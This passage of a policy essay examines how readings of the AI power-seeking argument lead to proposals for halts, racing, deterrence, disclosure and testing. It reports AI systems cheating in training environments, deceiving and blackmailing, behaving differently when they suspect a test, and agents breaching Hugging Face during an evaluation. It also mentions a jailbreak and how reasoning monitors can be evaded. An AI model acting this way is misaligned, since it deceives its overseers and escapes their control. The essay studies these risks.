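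Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that people who aren't concerned about misalignment might support one to prevent mass unemployment or misuse. So someone could support the treaty without holding the strong reading, for example because she thinks catastrophe is unlikely but still considers the risk intolerable.

### Building it first

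The argument for building first also starts from the danger:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever careful people do.
2. A careless or hostile builder is more likely to lose control of it, or to use it badly.
3. A careful developer in the lead could make its own system safe in time.
4. That developer could then use its system, or its head start, to protect everyone else.

The early argument for building first was that safety researchers should design a benevolent superintelligence to take control of the world before a ruinous one could. The speakers in Grace's comic dialogue abandon this plan after 15 years. The argument now is usually that a company should stay at the front of the field. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. They also list an essay by Amodei among the proposals to race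 ahead while slowing opponents.

Step 3 can be consistent with the strong reading because "default" has two meanings here. MIRI takes the default to be what will happen with anything like present methods. A developer can take it to be what will happen if nobody makes a special effort, much as Omohundro's drives appear unless someone counteracts them. This part of their dispute comes from the wording, because both will agree that catastrophe is the default outcome even though only the developer has a reason to start a company.

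Developers mainly hope to complete step 3 by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it would be more likely to cause the catastrophe. Early systems would also have to be either already aligned or controlled firmly enough that people could get honest work out of them. Some researchers are working on that kind of control, which is a partial answer to this concern. Scher and colleagues grant that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

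Grace disputes step 1. She thinks people in AI safety dismissed slowing down before they had examined it, partly because they assumed that valuable technologies are inevitable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. If economic forces are that weak, fairly modest obstacles might delay AI. Grace also doesn't think that slowing down requires a grand treaty. Countries with different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without signing anything, because they had similar reasons for caution.

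She also doubts that AI development is an arms race. In a simple game, two players each choose whether to spend 1 unit building weapons. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that each player loses 10 units and neither gains any. A player who builds alone then loses 1 unit on average, which is worse than if neither had built. A player whose rival builds loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back. As in Carlsmith's example of the two countries, each player does best by copying the other. If destruction were almost certain, neither would have any reason to build.

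So the more confidently someone holds the strong reading, the less it supports racing. Grace's friends answered that there might be some small hope even with unsafe AI. They argued that if someone is going to build it anyway, and one side has slightly better values or would take more care, it is worth racing because the whole future depends on who wins. Grace replied that any humans with such power might create much the same good future, and that safety work could help the rival's system too. In one of her models, going as slowly as possible is best even against a rival who races, because a careful side can bring the other halfway to safety.

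Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives two reasons against slowing down. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a slowdown, so a later system could become far more powerful very suddenly. Restrictions also tend to fall on the companies that take safety seriously, while others avoid them by denying that they are building anything dangerous. MIRI's proposal partly addresses the first problem by limiting research and the second by demanding worldwide enforcement. Both objections apply more strongly to the looser kind of slowdown that Grace has in mind. She considers such questions open but tentatively guesses that trying to slow down is a good idea.

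Supporters of a halt and supporters of building first disagree mainly about whether other developers could be made to stop. MIRI agrees that one country should not expect to gain much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### Deterring rivals

The national version of the argument replaces the careful company with a country. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that the United States must therefore reach it before China, and that a comfortable lead would give Americans time to deal with safety. Leicht observes in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the essay treated the nationalisation of advanced AI as inevitable.

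A US congressional commission has proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks (a prominent AI safety advocate), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (who ran Scale AI, a company with a defence contract) think it would provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site, and that China would not stand by while the United States gained permanent dominance or lost control of the machine.

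*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that loss of control would be the default outcome of a full-throttle "intelligence recursion". In its example, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research and let the copies design the next generation. If this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. People could not safely rehearse the later stages, and present safeguards are unreliable. The paper's conclusion about loss of control resembles the strong reading, but it is based on the speed of the process and the lack of tests, and relies little on instrumental convergence.

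Instead of a race or a treaty, they propose deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all.
2. Rivals can detect such a project through spying and satellites.
3. They can disable it fairly easily, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by striking its data centres.
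4. Each state knows this, so none will dare to try for sole control.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. They advise keeping it stable while each state continues to strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI and keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down, but finds it implausible that threats of sabotage would stop AI progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation, because if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles could deter them, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A defender of Aschenbrenner's national project might welcome such protection against sabotage, since it would let the leading state keep its lead.

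Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them. These measures would reduce the chance of an accidental war, but they would not help much against a government that had decided the risk was worth taking.

Advocates of a national lead and advocates of mutual deterrence disagree about whether a rival would tolerate coming second. Deterrence and MIRI's treaty are more alike than they seem, since both might lead to an attack on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force, and MIRI's treaty includes that threat. They and MIRI still disagree about whether rivals would first accept inspections and strict limits on their own research, or would hold back only out of fear.

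### From the machine to the rival state

On the strong reading, the danger is that a machine pursues its own goals, so the nationality of its makers matters only if some would be more careful than others. In the national-security arguments, an obedient machine is also dangerous. If engineers found a way to make superintelligence do exactly what its owner wanted, MIRI's main reason for a halt would disappear. Rivals would still have a reason to sabotage the project, because an obedient superintelligence would give one state the means to dominate the rest. If the United States had no rivals, it would have no reason to hurry, but an unaligned machine would be just as dangerous.

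Hendrycks and colleagues take both dangers seriously, and they warn that officials who fear a rival more than they fear AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind, as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communism. They want a tolerance close to the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

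So they share much of MIRI's view of acceptable risk. But a reader who accepts only their account of rivalry can use the same warnings about superintelligence to argue for developing AI faster.

### The directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

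Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, which looked to users like a halt. The order had not required the company to cut off American customers.

Lutnick's stated reason was misuse. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern could use the models. Mayer Brown identifies two legal bases: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Neither account mentions a fear that the models might escape human control.

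The episode began with a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that an Amazon researcher found it and that Amazon's chief executive told officials, who feared it would help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

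The evidence behind the order remains unclear. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that most of what the public knew came second-hand, often from people with an interest in the outcome. One single-source report suggested that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this. In a *letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence.

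Lutnick's next decisions also fit a fear of misuse better than a fear of loss of control. On 26 June, he let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Some of them run critical infrastructure, and officials who feared that Mythos would seek power would have been unlikely to restore access there first. At the end of the month, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, after what he described in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) as an evaluation of "diversion risks".

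Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to future models for testing and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Bove reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A model could be aligned in the usual AI safety sense and still act against US interests, because the user whose intentions it follows might be a foreign spy.

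Fear of rivals doesn't fully explain the order either. The order covered every foreign person regardless of country, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that some allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems, and that the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China. The order shows that a government can shut down a leading model very quickly, but it is poor evidence that this government accepted the doctrine that such models will seek power.

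### Do the warnings fulfil themselves?

Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of powerful models. Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that one reaps what one sows.

Leicht had made a more careful argument of this kind in 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. He uses "securitisation" to mean the shift of AI and decisions about it from civilian and commercial circles to the national-security establishment. In his account, influential people predict this shift, others adapt their proposals to it, and money and attention follow until the prediction comes true. Meanwhile, people stop asking whether the shift is a good idea.

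Many of those who make the prediction could gain from it. Large developers could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could win lasting business. Safety advocates might hope that a Republican administration would regulate a strategic weapon more willingly than a commercial product. Leicht also saw little sign in 2025 that securitisation had begun. American defence contracts for AI were small, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms.

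He fears that securitisation would let governments dismiss outside experts by citing secret information and would be very hard to reverse. He also expects it to raise the risk of war and weaken the competition that put American companies ahead. A military race could make developers cut more corners on safety than a commercial one.

The June order seems to support Leicht's critics, who could say that governments were always going to step in once models became good at hacking. Leicht had allowed that an external shock might overcome the obstacles, and the report of a jailbreak looks like such a shock. But without years of talk about AI as a weapon, officials might have treated the report as an ordinary software problem. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the officials believed beforehand. The order's withdrawal within three weeks is weak evidence against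 Leicht's claim that securitisation is irreversible, although Anthropic ended up working more closely with the government than before.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) focuses on standards. Engineers judge a dangerous system against a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach for nuclear power. He recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought technical experts should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept.

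Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. These groups cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail traditional tests. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", because words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) still sound reassuring but have lost their strict engineering meaning. This could make the United States less secure, since an adversary could exploit unreliable models inside its defences.

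This criticism fits some uses of the doctrine much better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, though they want states to integrate AI into command systems carefully. Scher and colleagues at MIRI draw the opposite lesson from existential risk. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent chance of extinction, and they want AI held to a stricter standard. The argument from existential risk lowers the safety threshold only when someone adds that a rival is about to win. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that premise too, calling the comparison between AI and nuclear proliferation largely unfounded.

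### Are AI safety advocates seeking power?

If power helps with almost any goal, it should also help people whose goal is to make AI safe. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, preferring to hire people who worry about AI risk, and trying to control which values AI systems acquire. He also notes that safety advocates were involved in founding three leading AI companies.

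Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks more power than most advocacy groups do, though he accepts that nobody achieves much without some power and does not accuse anyone of selfishness. He attributes this partly to members' tendency to judge actions by their results. Gaining power is an obvious step for people who reason this way, while those guided by rules or virtues may find it distasteful. Members also feel great urgency and expect the rest of the world to act too late. Outsiders cannot easily tell a group that wants power for everyone's good from one that wants it for itself, so they resist both. Ngo counts the open-source AI movement as one form of this resistance.

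Applied to machines, his argument would be a version of the pursuit claim, and his evidence does not support the catastrophe claim. The people he describes raise funds and lobby, and most of them would presumably refuse to seize a government even if they expected to succeed. But his argument applies directly to building first. A group that wants to reach superintelligence before anyone else, in order to protect everyone, is asking outsiders to trust it with enormous power because of its stated motives.

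Ngo recommends that safety advocates inform the public, support ways of preventing anyone from gaining too much power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. Above all, he wants them to stop thinking it is their job to ensure a good outcome, because people who think so will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Supporters of a halt could object that a treaty will fail unless it binds the unwilling. MIRI's plan would certainly need a great deal of power, though governments would hold it.

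One later commenter accepted Ngo's facts but thought his advice had proved nearly irrelevant. The commenter argued that American politics polarises any prominent issue and that only electoral reform could change this. Safety advocates therefore have to choose between keeping AI obscure and fighting over it in public, however modestly they behave. If the commenter is right, advocates who gave up influence to look less threatening would face much the same opposition and be less able to answer it.

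## Policies from weaker readings and from rejecting the claim

Many people think the strong reading is false or unproven, but they also disagree about policy. Some want to keep developing AI under light rules, while others want to build machines with no goals of their own. Defence analysts want better testing. Other critics think the argument from power-seeking is too weak to justify special restrictions on AI.

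### Keep building, disclose problems and control chips

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei gives a "more moderate" reading, in which training can produce dangerous behaviour nobody predicted. He rejects both the view that AI will inevitably seek power and the view that it could never turn on people.

In an Anthropic experiment that illustrates Amodei's point, researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei says this happened because Claude had decided it must be a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. The idea that Claude saw itself as bad is Anthropic's interpretation, but nobody reasoning only from the usefulness of power would have predicted either the problem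 or the solution.

Four further beliefs lead from this reading to his policy:

1. "Powerful AI" could arrive within one or two years. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies.
2. Nobody yet knows how likely such a system is to go wrong.
3. Strict laws often backfire, and they bind people who doubt the danger and might be right.
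4. Authoritarian governments would not join a halt, and nobody could make them.

Amodei wants companies to train models on a written statement of values, examine their internal workings, monitor how they behave in use and publish any problems. He wants the law to require this kind of openness from large developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are examples of such laws, and both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. If the disclosures reveal a specific danger, lawmakers can write stricter rules for it.

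Amodei would also refuse to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He thinks this would hold China back for a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Semafor summarises the aim as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei admits that these goals conflict.

The moderate reading supports the disclosure laws, because people have to look for a danger they cannot predict. It gives much less support to the chip controls, because Amodei's main reason for those doesn't depend on AI seeking power. He argues that a dictatorship with obedient AI could become almost impossible to overthrow and might conquer other countries.

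Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Mowshowitz thinks the remedies are far too small. He agrees with the chip controls and accepts disclosure as a fine place to start, but he thinks the present course is likely to kill everyone and that Amodei offers only "a slight moderation" of it. The essay does not propose preparing the means to slow down later. Mowshowitz also objects to "autonomy risks", Amodei's term for the danger of AI acting against people, because he thinks it sounds so civilised that readers who would rather not hear about a takeover can easily ignore it.

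Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a change in Anthropic's position. In 2023, the company wrote that it should act as though the situation might be very dangerous unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026, Amodei writes that much stronger action will depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger. Uncertainty that was a reason for caution under the 2023 rule is therefore a reason to wait under the 2026 one. Stewart adds that Amodei expects superhuman AI within a few years yet seems to think there is enough time to make it safe by trial and error. If Amodei is right about the timing, the evidence from disclosure laws might come too late.

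Amodei answers that demanding too much also does harm. He thinks sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 caused a backlash, after which many American policymakers denied that AI carried any risk. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with economic and political interests in AI. Neither offers much evidence for his explanation, though his advice depends on it. If alarming language caused the backlash, softer language might win stronger laws. If organised opponents caused it, they will probably oppose mild proposals as well.

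Amodei is also much more certain about how governments will behave than about how advanced AI will. He says nobody can predict AI's behavior from first principles, yet he calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing development "fundamentally untenable". He could reply that governments have a long record of pursuing military advantage, while nobody has yet observed AI of the kind he describes. But governments have also signed arms treaties, and MIRI's proposal includes the inspections and threats of force that he says are missing. He later moved some way towards his critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which calls for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of development.

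### Machines without goals, or unsure of them

Because instrumental convergence applies only to agents, someone can accept even the strong reading and conclude that people should build AI that isn't an agent. On this view, the danger comes from combining greater intelligence with goals, not from the intelligence itself.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain what people have observed and another that uses those theories to answer questions. If asked whether a drug will shrink a tumour, it might give a probability of 70 percent. It would not have the goal of making the drug succeed or getting anyone to take its advice. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating, before an agent acts, the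 probability that the action would cause harm. A separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), suggests that people could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of specialised services. In a hospital, one system might read scans, another check prescriptions for dangerous combinations and a third plan the surgeons' week. Each would do a limited job and stop. Other services could develop new ones, so even very rapid progress would not require a single agent with plans for the world. Unlike Bengio, who wants to avoid goals altogether, Drexler allows limited goals and tries to avoid systems that pursue broad ones over long periods.

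Stuart Russell would still build agents but give them a different objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, as he and three colleagues explained in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

Suppose a gardening robot is considering whether to cut down an old tree. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner would like this, which would be worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. If it cuts down the tree without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces the plan and lets her switch it off when she objects, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch in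 her hands. In general:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

U is the unknown value of the plan to the owner, 0 is the value of stopping, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value the robot expects if it lets her choose, and the right side is the value it expects if it makes the choice itself.

The formula assumes that the owner always knows what she wants. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, whether or not the plan is good. Letting her choose is then worth 3, which is still better than the 2 the robot gets by ignoring her. If she is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. In this example, it should leave the decision to her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. So a robot that is 95 percent sure she wants the tree cut down will overrule her if she makes mistakes even 10 percent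 of the time.

This is a serious weakness, because a machine that keeps learning about people will become more confident. If its confidence is justified, overruling her might serve her well. But if it has learned that she wants more light in the kitchen and has never considered that her father planted the tree, it would be confident and wrong, and would no longer have a reason to listen when she reached for the switch. Russell's supporters can reply that designers should design the machine to allow for preferences it has not thought of, but nobody knows how to do this reliably for a machine much more capable than its designers.

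Thorstad doubts that the problem Russell tried to solve is as general as it looks, because current language models already take account of unstated aims. But Russell's proposal is about AI systems wanting what people want, which is different from understanding it.

Users will probably want agents anyway. A firm that can buy advice on moving its records will often pay more for a system that moves them. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds the same pressure in defence. An AI that plans operations is more useful when connected to command systems, and one that is good at hacking is more useful with direct internet access. The abilities that make a system most valuable, such as working alone for long periods, also make it hardest to align.

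It is also easy to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A short program could query a Scientist AI for the action most likely to make a company richer, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. The model might still have no goal, but the system as a whole would pursue one. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is a partial answer, because it lets people use agents while a model designed to have no goal of its own checks their actions. It works only if the model's probabilities are accurate and everyone who runs a powerful agent uses it, so the proposal would eventually need a law or a treaty.

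Drexler can answer that specialised services will often be cheaper and easier to control, and that firms can use agents for limited jobs. The Hugging Face incident shows that limiting the job isn't enough to control an agent, because each agent involved had only one narrow task. Drexler's services would also have limits on what they could access and how they could communicate, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to have such limits too.

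### Testing for misalignment

Engineers are used to systems that behave in ways their makers didn't intend. The simplest form of this reading treats misalignment as another such defect, which buyers should test for before they rely on a product. It appeals to people who want to use AI soon and are impatient with talk of a takeover.

The US Department of Defense wants to use AI quickly, and its January 2026 strategy, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. A glossary from one of the department's offices defines it as how far models represent human preferences or values, while CNAS defines it as whether a system pursues the objectives people intended. One officer could read "imperfect alignment" as a slight bias in a model's answers and another could read it as a model working against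 its operators, so they would be accepting very different risks.

Armed forces have learned from fatal accidents that software can be unreliable. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS writes that decades of testing have worked reasonably well for ordinary software, because engineers can follow its rules step by step. They cannot do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

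CNAS therefore wants to manage misalignment through testing and purchasing, but it treats misalignment as separate from ordinary defects, though related to them. Improving an inaccurate targeting system reduces its mistakes, but a system that has learned to look for the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves. This kind of error may also stay hidden until conditions change. In one experiment, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right.

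A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous version. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more. Amodei cites the same research as a reason not to rely on the tests companies run before releasing a model.

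CNAS's best answer is to test the safeguards as well as the model. A team of people would get the access the model will have, such as an email account and a code repository, and try to cause harm without being caught. If they leaked a secret file, the safeguards would have failed, whatever the model's motives. This test doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but the team can only try attacks they think of, and a model much better at hacking might find a route they missed.

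Some tests could make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive. If the government refused to buy models that wrote such plans, developers could train them to leave the plans out without making them any less deceptive. CNAS therefore wants officials who understand alignment research, independent evaluators, and ways for developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

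It also suggests that agencies buy from at least two developers, so that one model can check another and a single fault does not affect everything. This may not be enough because, as Amodei notes, AI companies use similar training methods, so their models may fail in similar ways. Two suppliers are still better than one if their methods differ, but the buyer would have to know how each trained its model.

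The Hugging Face incident, four months after the CNAS paper, strengthens the case for testing safeguards. A team of skilled hackers with the agents' access might well have found the ways out before the agents did. But the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time, so testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Supporters of a halt can also argue that testing is no use if people cannot recover from the first serious failure. CNAS partly agrees, warning that people might be unable to reverse the damage if a model copied itself to outside computers or if a misaligned model helped to train its successors. It still wants the government to adopt AI quickly, because it expects the advantage to go to whichever country can trust its systems.

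### Treating AI as an ordinary technology

Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals whose survival depended on it, an ancestry machines don't share. LeCun has opposed restrictions on AI research and prefers that governments regulate particular uses.

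LeCun's argument is a good one against the claim that machines will acquire an instinct for power, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument, which needs no such instinct. The two could agree that machines have no survival instinct and still disagree about what a chess robot would do. Amodei understands LeCun to hold that developers will train AI to do what people ask, so a dangerous impulse would have no source. Amodei replies that models have already deceived people, blackmailed fictional people and cheated without anyone intending it. LeCun can answer that these are faults of language models, which he regards as a dead end, and that engineers could build safety into the objectives of a better kind of machine. That answer would also need evidence, because the better machine does not yet exist.

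Another argument for scepticism is that extreme precautions cost more than they are worth. A robot has to survive to fetch the coffee, but armed guards to protect it would cost far more than the coffee is worth. Bostrom imagined a machine that makes 32 paperclips and then acquires more and more resources to check its count. No business would pay for a hundredth check, so buyers will want machines that can judge when extra effort is not worth the expense. Such machines would have little reason to take over the world. Someone who reasons this way might want spending limits, audits and legal liability for AI, but would see no need to stop building it.

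The weak point of this argument is that someone has to make the machine care about the cost. A machine with a spending limit might try to get round it, for example by earning its own money. Businesses also give machines open-ended instructions, such as to get as many clicks as possible. A sceptic can reply that companies also tell human managers to make as much money as possible, and restrain them with budgets, auditors and courts. These restraints have worked tolerably well with people, but they might not work with a machine that could deceive the auditor.

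The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit much from it. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes can kill. They also doubt that a system would obtain control over anything important without first proving reliable in less important work. They expect that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

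They therefore want policies that make society resilient, so that it can limit the damage from accidents and misuse and recover quickly. They oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because this would concentrate power and a single failure could then do more harm. Amodei reaches almost the opposite conclusion, wanting to keep advanced chips from China because he fears concentrated power in the hands of a dictatorship.

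Slow adoption offers less protection against systems that cause harm before anyone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at OpenAI, and the attack did not depend on a hospital or bank trusting them first. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the breach was a familiar kind of security failure, which stricter isolation and closer monitoring would have stopped. That is plausible for the July incident, but it would become less plausible if well-isolated agents kept escaping as they grew more capable. A record of reliable work would also not establish that a model was safe if it behaved well only when it suspected a test.

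### Has policy attention outrun the argument?

Thorstad makes the narrower claim that unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it, and that no such argument supports the current concern. He gives three signs of that concern. In 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a charity, received more than $600 million for work on the risk. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

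Thorstad considers the argument from power-seeking one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. The other, which he has also criticised, is that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. He suggests that if both are weak, it may be better to give more priority to poverty, global health, climate change or the harms AI causes now. He describes his paper as adding urgency to the search for better arguments, and does not claim to have shown that the risk is zero.

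A government can have good reason to act on a weak argument if acting places only a small burden on people and the possible loss is enormous. People insure their houses without any argument that the houses will burn down. Thorstad could answer that insurers have records of past fires, whereas nobody has records of past AI takeovers, and that money spent on a speculative danger cannot buy malaria nets. This reply is much stronger against a $600 million donation than against a law requiring a few large companies to publish their test results.

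His examples also come from a period when politicians were paying unusual attention to existential risk. Amodei writes that by 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead, even though the danger was closer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models doesn't support the complaint either, because its stated reason was misuse.

### The same weakness, different policies

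Amodei and Thorstad both object to the pessimists' inference that AI will seize power because power is useful. The sceptical argument about the downsides of seizing power also applies to this inference, because a machine that weighs those downsides may have no good reason to take power even though power would help it. Yet Amodei wants new laws and chip controls, while Thorstad questions whether the danger deserves so much of governments' attention.

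Amodei and Thorstad disagree about what follows if the argument fails. Amodei notes that once the simple theory's assumptions no longer hold, people should worry less about its particular story of power-seeking but more about behaviour nobody has thought of. On this view, the theory's failure doesn't show that AI is safe, and it leaves people unable to say when AI might cause harm. Thorstad treats the theory as a reason people have given for expecting a catastrophe, so its failure weakens the case for expecting one, and those who make that case need to find other evidence.

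Which comparison fits better depends on evidence from outside the theory. Amodei counts the deception, blackmail and cheating that researchers have already observed as such evidence, and he expects far more capable systems very soon. Thorstad thinks results from harmless tasks are weak evidence about catastrophic ones. A third person could agree with both about the theory and still side with Narayanan and Kapoor because she expects institutions to adapt in time.

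Their disagreement also varies with the policy. Suppose both thought there was a 1 percent chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity. Both might support a law requiring large developers to report dangerous behaviour, because the burden would be small and the reports would help them judge whether 1 percent was too high or too low. Both might oppose a worldwide halt, which would be far more burdensome. People who agreed on the 1 percent would still disagree about chip controls, because the case for those controls depends much more on what they expect China to do with obedient machines than on that risk.

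## How much of the policy dispute comes from the ambiguity

People who cite the same doctrine might support opposed policies because they read it differently. They might also disagree about facts, such as how quickly AI will improve, or have different values or interests. Some may barely know the doctrine. If ambiguity causes most of the dispute, disagreement should shrink once people explain what they take the doctrine to mean.

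### Do the sceptics know the doctrine?

Many AI experts have had little exposure to AI safety theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 of them, about two thirds of them academics. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, however, 21 percent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

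Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Even so, 78 percent of the whole sample (the body of the paper gives 77) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

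Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises, but the evidence for this is weak. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had each participant read a short passage from a warning by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner or the technologist Bill Joy, or from an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on opinions.

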